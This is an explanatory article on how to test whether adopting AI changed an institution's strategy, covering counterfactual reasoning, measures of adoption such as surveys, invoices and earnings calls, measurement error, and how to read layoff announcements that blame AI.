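# How to test whether adopting AI changed an institution's strategy

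## What does it mean to say that AI changed an institution's strategy?

Companies, government agencies and armed forces are buying many artificial intelligence (AI) tools, and people inside and outside them often say that these tools changed the institution's strategy. They might say that a bank closed its branches because of AI, or that an army fights differently because of it. Such a statement combines the claim that the institution's strategy changed with the claim that adopting AI caused the change, so the institution would have done something else without it. Testing the second claim requires causal inference, the part of statistics and social science used to try to separate what an action caused from what happened alongside it. Economists, epidemiologists and political scientists developed most of its methods for other questions, such as whether a medicine works.

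Adoption here means an organisation deliberately introducing an AI tool into its work, so staff using a chatbot on their own initiative doesn't count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function and workers used it in 23% of firms, though either kind of use could happen without the other.

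Thomas, in *Mapping Strategic Management Research*, starts from the business historian Alfred Chandler's definition of strategy as setting an enterprise's basic long-term goals, then choosing the courses of action and allocating the resources to reach them. The economist Van den Steen (2013), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, defines strategy by what it does, as the smallest set of choices that can guide all the others. In this model, a choice is more strategic the longer it persists and the more other choices depend on it. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* also judges a decision by its interdependence with the institution's other decisions, other actors' decisions and later decisions, rather than by how important it seems. By this standard, an expensive software contract need not be strategic if no other decision depends on it. Institutions outside business also have strategies, and Van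 den Steen's examples include a central bank in a financial crisis and a health agency in an epidemic.

An institution's strategy is its lasting choices about its goals, use of resources, structure and rules for making decisions.

### From buying a tool to changing goals

A tool can do several things to an institution short of changing its strategy. It helps to arrange them as a ladder. Take an imaginary tax office that acquires software for spotting suspicious returns:

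1. The office buys the tool.
2. Auditors use it.
3. Tasks get faster: an auditor checks a return in twenty minutes instead of an hour.
4. Individual decisions change: auditors investigate some people whom they would have passed over, and leave others alone.
5. Resources and structure shift: the office closes regional branches and moves the posts to a central data unit.
6. Goals change: the office stops trying to recover as much unpaid tax as it can and tries to prevent mistakes before people file.

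Closing the branches and changing the goal are changes of strategy, but checking returns faster is not, however large the saving. Changed decisions and changed strategy are harder to tell apart. As Thomas recounts, the management scholars Mintzberg and Waters distinguished the strategy an organisation intends from the one it realises, which they defined as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". A single odd case doesn't make a pattern, but if auditors drift for years towards small businesses and away from large ones, the office has a new strategy even though nobody announced one.

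Evidence for a low rung doesn't establish a higher one, though the vocabulary can make it seem to. Bonney and colleagues found that 45% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in their strategy function. This doesn't show that AI changed the firms' strategies, because they may have used it to write up plans they already had.

Firms can buy an AI tool that some of their workers never use, and those who do use it may save time without taking on new responsibilities. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms that had all bought Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. A lottery gave half of the workers a licence. Of those, 10% never used the tool, and average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. Workers who used it in at least half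 of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 31%. Averaged over everyone who won the lottery, the saving was 1.3 hours. Time in meetings did not change, and the study found no sign that people had taken on new responsibilities.

The experiment could not have detected a change in company strategy, so it doesn't show that AI leaves strategy unchanged. It compared workers at the same firm, and a new strategy would have reached winners and losers of the lottery alike. It also ran in 2023 and 2024 with an early version of the tool, and no firm could buy more than 300 licences.

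Later tools have much larger effects on tasks, but the gap remains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers and estimated that successive generations of AI tools, ending with autonomous coding agents, raised coding activity by a cumulative 180%. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, that increase led to 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage. The gain shrank before it reached the firm's output, let alone its strategy.

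Government agencies report something similar on a smaller scale. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences over three months. Users saved a little time on most tasks, but the evaluators found no evidence that productivity had improved, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement either. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that users in its own trial saved 19 minutes a day, and users said they spent the time on other work, including strategic planning. They could spend more time on strategic planning without changing the department's strategy.

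In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, did with 20 people in 2022 the targeting work that had required 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Maven is decision-support software, which gathers data and recommends or ranks options for a human who decides. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it. Maven sped up the targeting of artillery and missiles, but this did not by itself change the military's doctrine for planning air sorties, which still sets aside 72 hours, as it has for decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless the institution also changes who decides and who checks. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns armed forces against letting efficiency and tactical impact take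 the place of deliberate strategy.

### What the institution would have done otherwise

When we say that AI caused an institution to move its money or change its goals, we are comparing what the institution did with a counterfactual, or what it would have done over the same period without AI. Statisticians write the outcome as Y(1) if the institution adopts AI and Y(0) if it does not, so the effect of adoption is Y(1) − Y(0).

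Nobody can observe both. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a phrase that *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) and most other treatments repeat. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) mentions one way out, which is to find identical twins, treat one of them, and have good grounds to believe that nothing else separates their outcomes. The US Army has no twin. Researchers therefore mostly estimate averages over many institutions. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) distinguishes the average effect over a whole population from the average effect on those who actually received the treatment. For claims about institutions that adopted AI the second is usually the relevant one. Econometricians abbreviate it ATT, and with E standing for an average it is:

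ATT = E[Y(1) | adopted] − E[Y(0) | adopted]

The first term is easy, since one can look at what adopters did. The second is what adopters would have done without adopting, and no dataset contains it. Researchers have to estimate it from something else, and the two most natural substitutes both fail. Some invented numbers show why. Let Y be the share of a company's budget that goes to new lines of business, in per cent:

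| | Before | After | After, had nobody adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 32 | 28 |
| Non-adopters | 10 | 18 | 18 |

The true average effect on adopters is 32 − 28 = 4 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison gives 32 − 20 = 12, three times the true effect, because the adopters would have risen 8 points anyway as the market grew. Comparing adopters with non-adopters afterwards gives 32 − 18 = 14, because the adopters were already 10 points ahead when they bought the tool. In a recession that cut every company's spending on new ventures, a before-and-after comparison could instead make a helpful tool look harmful. The standard correction, difference-in-differences, subtracts the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change and gets 12 − 8 = 4. It works here only because the invented companies would all have risen by the same 8 points without AI.

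Both substitutes appear in the cases above. The Maven figure of 20 people against 2,000 is a before-and-after comparison across nineteen years, and much besides Maven changed in the Army over that time. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers, and it says its evaluation had no counterfactual.

Institutions that volunteer to adopt AI already differ from those that do not, which is an example of selection into adoption. A confounder is something that affects both adoption and the outcome, such as a new chief executive who buys AI and also sells off a division, but would have sold the division without AI.

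Two further problems are anticipation and spillover. Anticipation is a change in behaviour before adoption, because people expect adoption or better AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of firms reported no effect of AI so far on their employment or productivity, yet firms forecast that it would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. If a firm freezes hiring because of such a forecast, it has changed course before the tool has done anything, and its "before" figures no longer show how it would behave without AI. Spillover is an effect on institutions that did not adopt. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) explains that the notation Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that each unit responds only to its own treatment. If a company without AI cuts its prices to keep up with a rival that has it, that assumption fails, and the company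 no longer shows what would have happened without AI.

### When the strategy comes first

A change in strategy can also lead an institution to adopt AI. Chandler concluded from his histories of American companies that a company's strategy in time determined its structure, and strategy can determine a company's choice of software in the same way. For example, a bank might decide to close its high-street branches and then buy a chatbot to serve the customers who used them. If many banks did this, the data would show that banks with chatbots close more branches, even though the chatbots didn't cause the closures.

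The US military has adopted AI partly because it was ordered to modernise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite a memorandum of January 9, 2026, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the whole department to open its data to AI, and they describe rapid adoption as the Pentagon's declared goal. If the units with the most AI later reorganise the most, the order to modernise may explain both the adoption and the reorganisation.

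The order of events helps show whether AI changed a strategy, but it isn't conclusive. If a bank closed branches before it introduced a chatbot, AI may have played no part, or the bank may have closed them because it expected chatbots to take over the work. In the second case, the prospect of AI was a cause. Adoption and strategy can also influence each other. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020 and had made it central to its targeting by 2022. Maven's success there then became an argument for spreading such systems across the force. Early adoption may therefore have shaped the strategy that now drives later adoption, so anyone making a causal claim has to specify which purchase and which change of strategy they mean.

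### An average effect and a single case

"Does adopting AI lead tax offices to close branches?" and "Did AI cause this tax office to close its branches?" are different questions, not the same question at two scales. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) shows how wide the gap between them can be, even with perfect data.

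In their example, a randomised trial establishes that a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took the medicine and is healthy, but the trial can't establish whether she would have been healthy without it. Perhaps the medicine helps two thirds of children and harms the rest, in which case every healthy child who took it, including Ann, is healthy because of it. Or perhaps it helps one third and has no effect on the others, in which case half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results. The chance that the medicine helped Ann is therefore somewhere between 1/2 and 1, and a bigger trial would not narrow that range. The lower limit is the rise in the success rate divided by the success rate among the treated, which is (2/3 − 1/3) ÷ 2/3 = 1/2.

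The same arithmetic applies when the cases are tax offices rather than children and the outcome is closing branches rather than health. An average effect of zero would not rule out that the tool caused a particular office to centralise either, since it may have led some offices to centralise and kept as many others from doing so. Narrowing the range takes evidence about that office, such as how it reached the decision.

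Even complete knowledge of one case may not show how much of the change was due to AI. Suppose the tax office closed ten branches because the software could take over their work, the treasury had cut the office's budget, and a new director was willing to face the protests. If any one of these had been missing, all ten branches would have stayed open. Each of the three therefore has an effect of ten closures, which adds up to thirty when only ten branches closed. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) describes the same problem in medicine. One heart attack can be attributable to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, so the shares assigned to separate causes usually add up to more than 100%. Any division of the ten closures between AI and the budget cut would be arbitrary.

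The philosopher J. L. Mackie, quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, called this kind of cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The software alone closes no branches, but together with the budget cut and the director it is enough to close ten. A merger with another agency might have closed them too. Joint causes also make the average effect in one group of offices a poor guide to the effect in others. If the software leads to closures only where budgets are falling, its average effect will depend on what share of the offices in the study had falling budgets.

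One can still ask whether the branches would have closed without the software if everything else had stayed the same. But the question must specify what the tax office would have done instead. Levine objects that attributable fractions leave the intervention unspecified, since people could lose weight by diet, surgery or famine, and the consequences for their health would differ. The tax office might have kept its old scoring rules, bought a rival product or waited another year, and the software's effect could differ depending on which alternative it is compared with.

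## How can AI adoption and strategic change be measured?

To test whether adopting AI changed institutions' strategies, a researcher needs a record of which institutions adopted AI and when, and a separate record of what happened to their strategies. Both are hard to obtain. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) compiles estimates of the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025, which range from 9% to 78%. They vary so widely mostly because they count different things.

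Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, offers a framework for choosing among measures of AI activity. It separates inventing AI from using it, building it in-house from buying it, and what firms do from what investors think they do. A claim that adoption changed an institution's strategy is about what the institution did and how it used AI, whether it built the tool or bought it. Patents would help a researcher find companies that invent AI, but they would miss a bank that only bought a chatbot.

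### Asking firms and workers

The US Census Bureau asks employers about AI every two weeks, in a survey that rotates through a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. In the winter of 2025–26 it added a more detailed supplement, which about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those it approached. Bonney and colleagues found that the 18% of firms using AI between November and January accounted for 32% of employment. Of the firms using AI, 57% had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions that the supplement covered, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52% of adopters, followed by what Bonney and colleagues' summary calls "strategy and business development", at 45% of adopters, or about 8% of all firms. Because that second category includes business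 development, a firm that used a chatbot to look for new customers could tick it.

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and from November it asked about "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once. It rose because the new question counted the many firms that already used AI in marketing or administration. A researcher who dated each firm's adoption by its first "yes" would wrongly conclude that these firms adopted AI in November 2025.

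Even the new question may miss much of firms' AI use. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether firms use any of them for any purpose. About five times as many firms say yes as report using AI in production. The St. Louis Fed calculates that if the same ratio held in the United States, the American rate in early 2025 would have been 34%.

The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the old name. The change seems to have made little difference to the measured rate of AI use. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the series, shows 24.6% of businesses using AI just before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the two surveys after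 it.

Surveys of executives give much higher rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which 78% of the labour force works at firms that use AI. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is that the Atlanta survey weights firms by their number of employees. Firms with 250 or more employees are only 0.9% of American firms, but they have 56% of the jobs and are the most likely to adopt AI. Weighting the Census answers in the same way only raises the figure to 32%, however, so this can't be the whole explanation. The Atlanta survey also covered a broader range of technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and its figure for large language models alone is 54%. Who answers may matter too, since about one in ten Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used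 AI, while senior executives may feel some pressure to say that it does.

Managers can't report AI use they don't know about. Early surveys found a fair amount of AI use at work without management's knowledge or approval, although Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys, given how much use executives now report. Surveys of workers include this use, and in November 2025, 41% of the American workforce said they used generative AI for work. But employees' answers don't show whether the employer introduced the tool, so they measure use rather than adoption.

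### Records of hiring, spending and use

Researchers can also infer adoption from job advertisements and résumés. They can count advertisements that ask for AI skills, but a firm may never have filled the posts it advertised. *Measuring Firms’ Technology Use with Employees’ Job Data* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2021) instead uses résumés, which show the people a firm actually employed, including those who joined through an acquisition. Both sources are good at identifying firms that build their own AI, but they can miss firms that buy it, such as a law firm that subscribes to an AI tool without hiring anyone.

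The AI share of a company's hiring can be a misleading measure. Suppose a company hires 100 people in one year, 10 of them AI specialists. The next year it freezes most other recruitment and hires 50 people, again including 10 AI specialists. The AI share of its hiring has doubled, although it hired no more specialists, and the freeze is shrinking its workforce. In a dataset of such companies, AI hiring would seem to reduce employment.

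Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, work out the general case for an index that the OECD publishes, which is the growth of AI hiring minus the growth of all hiring. If one fits a line relating employment growth g to this index R, the slope is

β = [(γ − 1) Cov(Δlog H, g) + δ Var(u) + Cov(u, η)] / Var(R)

H is total hiring, γ is how strongly AI hiring moves with total hiring, and u is the part of AI hiring that moves independently of it. δ is the effect people want to know, and η is everything else that affects employment. In the example, the freeze did not affect AI hiring, so γ is 0 and the first term is negative even if δ is 0. The three terms can't be separated using the index alone, so the slope can be positive or negative even when AI has no effect. If the publisher released the underlying counts, the first term would drop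 out. The last would remain, since a new owner might recruit AI specialists and cut the rest of the workforce at the same time. Bertamini and colleagues also tested the index on European countries. A one-standard-deviation rise was associated with about 0.5 percentage points less employment growth, but their data could reliably detect only effects at least 1.8 times as large.

Spending records are harder to inflate than survey answers. Ramp, an expense-management company, has records of its customers' card payments and invoices, and *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses Ramp's data to study AI spending firm by firm. Ramp's index, which Goldschlag reviews, shows that the share of its customers paying for AI rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026, though these customers aren't typical American businesses. An invoice shows the supplier, amount and date. It doesn't show free tools,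 AI bundled with software the firm already had, or whether anybody used what the firm paid for. Some workers in the Copilot experiment never used the licences their firms had bought.

A list of the software installed on a firm's computers has the same weakness, and it also misses any AI that staff use through a web browser. Records of what people do on their computers are better. The *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* (2026) uses data that Microsoft collects, mostly from desktops and laptops, to count people who spend at least 90 minutes a month on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and other services. The data cover rival suppliers, but the report assigns users to counties by their internet address, not to employers, so it can't identify which firms adopted AI.

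AI suppliers know which firms their customers are. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy and administer centrally. The records include each organisation's weekly number of active users and messages, and automated systems sorted the messages by task. Among organisations that had adopted by June 2025, the volume of text the tool produced grew roughly fourfold by March 2026, a change that a yes-or-no measure of adoption would have missed. The records do not cover those organisations' use of other companies' models, personal accounts, or their own software connected to OpenAI's models.

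Procurement records can be used for government agencies as invoices are for companies. They can show when an agency signed a contract, but AI may be one line in a much larger software contract, and months may pass before anyone uses it. Some governments also publish lists of their AI uses. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, draws on a US federal inventory with 3,611 entries and a British register of algorithmic tools. These lists show that asking whether an agency has adopted AI is too crude, since one agency may have a translation tool, a fraud detector and a chatbot for the public, and only the fraud detector is likely to change whom the agency investigates. Yet of the 44 recent studies of firms that Castellacci reviewed, only four recorded what the AI was for.

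### Talk about AI

Language models make it practical to measure AI adoption from the large amount of text that public companies produce. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) processed 340,361 earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. They used a keyword search to find sentences about AI and a language model to classify whether each one showed the company deploying, piloting or investing in it. General remarks such as "AI is top of mind for everyone today" did not count. A company counted as an adopter once it had qualifying sentences in two consecutive quarters, which excludes one-off remarks. The model's labels matched the human labels on 87.2% of 500 hand-labelled sentences.

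That check shows that the model reads a sentence much as a person would, but not that the sentence was true or described anything important. A small customer-service pilot counts as much as a rollout to the whole company. Managers have reasons to talk about AI when investors are excited about it, and a firm that thinks AI gives it an advantage may prefer to keep quiet. Rice and Guerrini warn that disclosure is not the same as adoption.

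Annual reports carry more legal risk. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports that large American companies file with the financial regulator, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in them. A language model scored each company from 1 to 5. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which requires AI in production with an expected financial result. The legal risk probably filters out some hype, although a company can still choose which true things to emphasise.

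A worse problem for anyone studying strategy is that the scale includes strategy in its measure of adoption. To score 5, a company's AI must be "a core component of the firm's strategy and financial performance". A study that used this score to measure adoption would therefore find that deep adopters had changed their strategies more often than others. Yu and colleagues make no causal claim, so this problem doesn't affect their own use of the scale.

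The main measures for the United States give these rates:

| Who is in the count | What counts as using AI | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All firms with employees (Bonney and colleagues) | Use in any business function, winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment (Bonney and colleagues) | The same | 32% |
| S&P 500 companies (Yu and colleagues) | Score of 4 or 5 for the 2025 annual report | 21% |
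| Workers (Allen) | Generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Listed companies (Rice and Guerrini) | AI use in two successive quarters of earnings calls, by end of 2025 | about 43% |
| Ramp's customers (Goldschlag) | Paid AI subscription, February 2026 | 48% |
| Firms weighted by employment (Allen) | Any AI technology, according to executives, November 2025 | 78% |

### Exposure

An exposure index measures to what extent AI could do the tasks of an occupation or firm. Researchers typically break an occupation into tasks and judge how much AI could help with each. They can then score a firm by the occupations of its staff without knowing whether anyone there has used AI. Economists rely on these indices because the main American surveys of jobs and wages have no questions about AI.

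An occupation's exposure to AI loosely predicts whether its workers use it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12% used generative AI for their jobs, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about 25%. People in more exposed occupations used it more, and the link was stronger among graduates and among employees with a say in decisions at work.

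An exposure index based on a firm's occupations has the same value just before and just after the firm adopts AI, so it can't show whether or when the firm adopted. If exposed firms change strategy more than others, AI may be the reason, but so may remote work, since many exposed jobs can also be done from home. Exposure is best used to predict which firms will adopt AI.

### Measuring strategy

No official survey measures strategic change, so researchers have to look for signs of it in an institution's goals, resources, structure and rules.

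Budgets are the obvious place to start, because moving money is hard and somebody has to approve it. But published accounts are often too coarse. Yu and colleagues have capital spending as a share of revenue for every company in their sample, but this ratio doesn't distinguish a new data centre from a new warehouse, and it can also rise because revenue fell. A single year's budget may reflect a one-off purchase, so a shift should last several years before it counts as strategy. This is difficult to test for generative AI, which most institutions have had only since 2023 or later.

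The mix of people a firm hires shows where it expects to grow. A bank that stops recruiting branch staff and recruits fraud analysts instead has probably changed its plans. But if the researcher already used AI hiring to identify adopters, the same recruits would count as both the cause and the effect.

For product lines, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used trademarks, product patents and changes in companies' product portfolios. These are public and dated, which makes them some of the better indicators for companies. They still need interpretation, because a toy company that launches fifty new toys every year hasn't changed its strategy when it launches another fifty, but it has if it starts selling insurance.

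Structure is harder to see from outside. Organisation charts and job titles can show that a department has moved under a new chief or that a layer of managers has gone, if the institution keeps the old charts. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) uses workers' job descriptions to measure organisation capital, the lasting know-how specific to one firm. A firm could build up a lot of this know-how without changing who reports to whom, so it is at most an indirect sign of a new structure.

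Delegated authority is the power to make certain decisions without asking anyone else. Institutions often write down who has it, as spending limits or lists of decisions that need a signature, but practice can differ from the written rules. For example, auditors in a tax office might still sign every decision to investigate, but follow the software's recommendation 99% of the time. The software may in effect be making the decisions, or it may be recommending the cases that the auditors would have picked anyway. To tell these apart, the office could hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases and see what the auditors choose.

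Armed forces and many agencies also have written doctrine or manuals. A revised manual has a date and an official status, so it is good evidence that the rules changed, but weaker evidence about behaviour. Practice can change while doctrine stays the same, as with Maven, and an army could publish a doctrine of AI-enabled warfare that its units ignore.

Annual reports and strategy documents are the easiest source to collect but, as with adoption, also the easiest to misread. A new strategy document may describe choices the institution made years ago or will never carry out. Measuring both adoption and strategy from the same document is especially risky. If a new communications director rewrites the annual report around AI and transformation, both measures jump in the same year and appear strongly linked, even though nothing else in the institution has changed.

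### When the adoption data are wrong

Any measure of AI adoption will put some institutions in the wrong group. Suppose AI lowers the share of a bank's staff who work in branches by 10 percentage points, and 30% of the banks in the non-adopting group secretly use AI, with the same effect. The share then falls by 10 points among the adopters and by an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points among the supposed non-adopters. Comparing the two groups therefore gives an effect of 7 points instead of 10.

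If in addition 20% of the supposed adopters bought a tool that nobody uses, the average fall among adopters is only 8 points, and the measured effect drops to 5. In general, if a share p of supposed non-adopters use AI and a share q of supposed adopters don't, then

measured effect = true effect × (1 − p − q)

A researcher who knew both shares could correct the estimate by dividing it by (1 − p − q), but silent use goes unreported, so p is usually a guess. Chatterji and colleagues face this problem when they compare ChatGPT Enterprise customers with other public companies. They removed known customers for OpenAI's other products from the comparison group but could not remove companies that use a rival's model, and they warn that this may make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are.

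Whether the 7-point estimate is wrong depends on the question. If the 30% are banks whose staff use chatbots on their own initiative, those banks are correctly counted as non-adopters, and 7 points is the effect of official adoption compared with letting staff decide for themselves. A bank deciding whether to buy licences may want that number, but it understates the effect of AI compared with no AI at all.

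Wrong adoption dates cause a similar error. Suppose the fall of 10 points happens as soon as a bank adopts, but the data record adoption a year late. If a study compares the two years before the recorded date with the two years after, one of the "before" years already contains the whole fall. The "before" average is then 5 points too low, and the study reports an effect of 5. The outcome also seems to fall a year before adoption, which looks the same as anticipation. Usage logs can date adoption too late when a company used another supplier first, and earnings calls can do so when managers wait to talk about AI until it works. Contracts tend to date it too early, because companies sign them before they start using the AI.

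When these errors are unrelated to the outcome, they shrink the estimate, so the true effect is at least as large as the finding. Errors related to the outcome can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose AI has no effect on branch staff, but a fifth of the supposed adopters, who never used it, cut their branch staff by 25 points to save money and told investors that AI was the reason. If nothing changed at the other banks, the study will find that AI lowered branch staff by 5 points.

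The error can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In the earlier example, AI causes a 10-point loss and 30% of the supposed non-adopters use it secretly. If those secret users are failing banks that would have lost 30 points without AI, they lose 40 with it, and the supposed non-adopters fall by 0.3 × 40 = 12 points on average. The adopters fall by only 10, so AI seems to have protected the branches.

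It is often hard to tell which kind of error a measure has. When Rice and Guerrini kept only sentences that the language model rated at 90 or more out of 100, the estimated slowdown in adopters' employment growth rose from 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points. This increase is consistent with misread sentences having diluted the effect. But the stricter rule also cut the number of matched pairs of companies from 1,296 to 633, so the larger figure may partly reflect a different set of companies. A better check is to repeat the analysis with a measure whose errors have different causes. Invoices would work, because a manager who exaggerates on an earnings call doesn't create a payment to an AI supplier by doing so. Annual reports would be a weaker check, because the same executives influence both the reports and the calls.

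## Can an institution's own explanation be trusted?

To show that AI changed an institution, people most often cite the institution's own statement that it did. The largest collection of such statements comes from layoff announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given, which has included AI since 2023. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total. In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694, or about 5%.

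A round of layoffs isn't necessarily a change of strategy, since a company can hire again a year later. But some announcements describe lasting choices. Procter & Gamble, for example, gave AI as one reason for its plan to employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by the end of the decade.

### What the job-cut count measures

Challenger, Gray & Christmas classifies job cuts by the reasons employers give. Visa attributed a 7% reduction in staff to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger classed those cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, was harder to classify. It eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing its members, but hospital leaders called that claim misleading. The *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) lists the 12 posts under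 "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for employers who blame new technology but only allude to AI.

In 2025 that category contained 20,219 cuts. In the first seven months of 2026 it contained only Montefiore's 12, while the AI category had already reached double its own total for all of 2025. Some of the rise in AI layoffs may therefore come from employers saying "AI" where they would once have said "technology". Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, thinks companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively.

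The categories add up to the total, so each cut is counted under a single reason, even if several causes were needed. A count like Challenger's would have to attribute all ten of the imaginary tax office's branch closures to the software, the budget cut or the new director.

The monthly totals also vary far more than AI use does. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The total rose sixteenfold from October to November, while the share of businesses using AI stayed at about 25%. A few large announcements can cause such a rise. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and that cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger records the full announced figure even when the cuts will take years. If it attributed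 Procter & Gamble's cuts to AI, they make up much of November's AI total, even though the company plans to spread them over the rest of the decade.

Counts of announced job cuts can be too high because, as CME Group (2026) cautions, some cuts remove posts that nobody held and others never take place. They can also be too low. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that a similar count by Goldman Sachs misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave.

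AI's share of announced cuts rose in a year when the total fell by 41%. Even without government jobs, which Washington cut heavily in 2025, the total fell by more than a fifth. AI's share could have risen because employers relabelled ordinary layoffs, or because AI layoffs grew while other causes eased. We can't tell which from the count, but it does show which employers blame AI in public, and when.

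### Asking executives directly

Surveys can question executives who have no announcement to defend. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms over the past three years and what they expected over the next three. In the March 2026 revision of the paper, more than 90% reported no effect on employment so far. A chart in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) shows that only about 60% expected no effect over the next three years, while about 20% expected AI to reduce employment. About two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which a count of layoffs would miss.

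These answers are consistent with Challenger's figures, because a few large employers can announce most of the layoffs while nine firms in ten notice nothing. The timing also differs, because two-thirds of the cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023 came in 2026, mostly after the survey had closed.

The executives' average prediction, a 0.7% cut in employment, is a forecast and should not be quoted as an effect AI has already had. People inside firms also disagree about what will happen, with American executives expecting a cut of 1.2% and American employees expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

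Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 748 senior financial executives over the same winter. They asked what changes AI had caused in each firm in 2025 and what changes it was expected to cause in 2026. They regard this as an advantage over ordinary company data, which mix the effect of AI with everything else. After weighting, the answers implied that AI would reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with large companies cutting jobs and smaller ones adding a few. The executives also expected routine clerical work's share of employment to fall by more than two percentage points over three years. A firm could therefore change what kind of staff it relies on without changing its headcount much.

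Executives have to estimate what would have happened without AI, and their answers suggest that this is hard. When asked directly, executives said that AI had raised productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied smaller gains, of about 0.8% in skilled services such as finance and 0.4% in other sectors. Baslandze and colleagues think that the extra revenue probably takes time to arrive. The executives may also have overestimated how much AI had helped.

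Baslandze and colleagues defend their respondents by showing that these executives are good at forecasting their own firms' sales and wage growth. I don't think this skill carries over to judging AI's effects.

Executives never find out how many people they would have employed without AI, so they can't learn from a bad estimate of that number as they can from a bad sales forecast, which they can compare with actual sales.

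### Reasons to credit AI, and reasons not to

Employers may exaggerate AI's role to please investors. The consultancy Oxford Economics argues that blaming AI for layoffs sounds better to investors than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls it "AI washing" when companies blame AI for layoffs that they would have made anyway. *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (University of Sydney, 2026) suggests Meta may be an example. In March 2026 the company announced that it would shut down its virtual-reality platform, and it may have presented the cost of that failure as a gain from AI.

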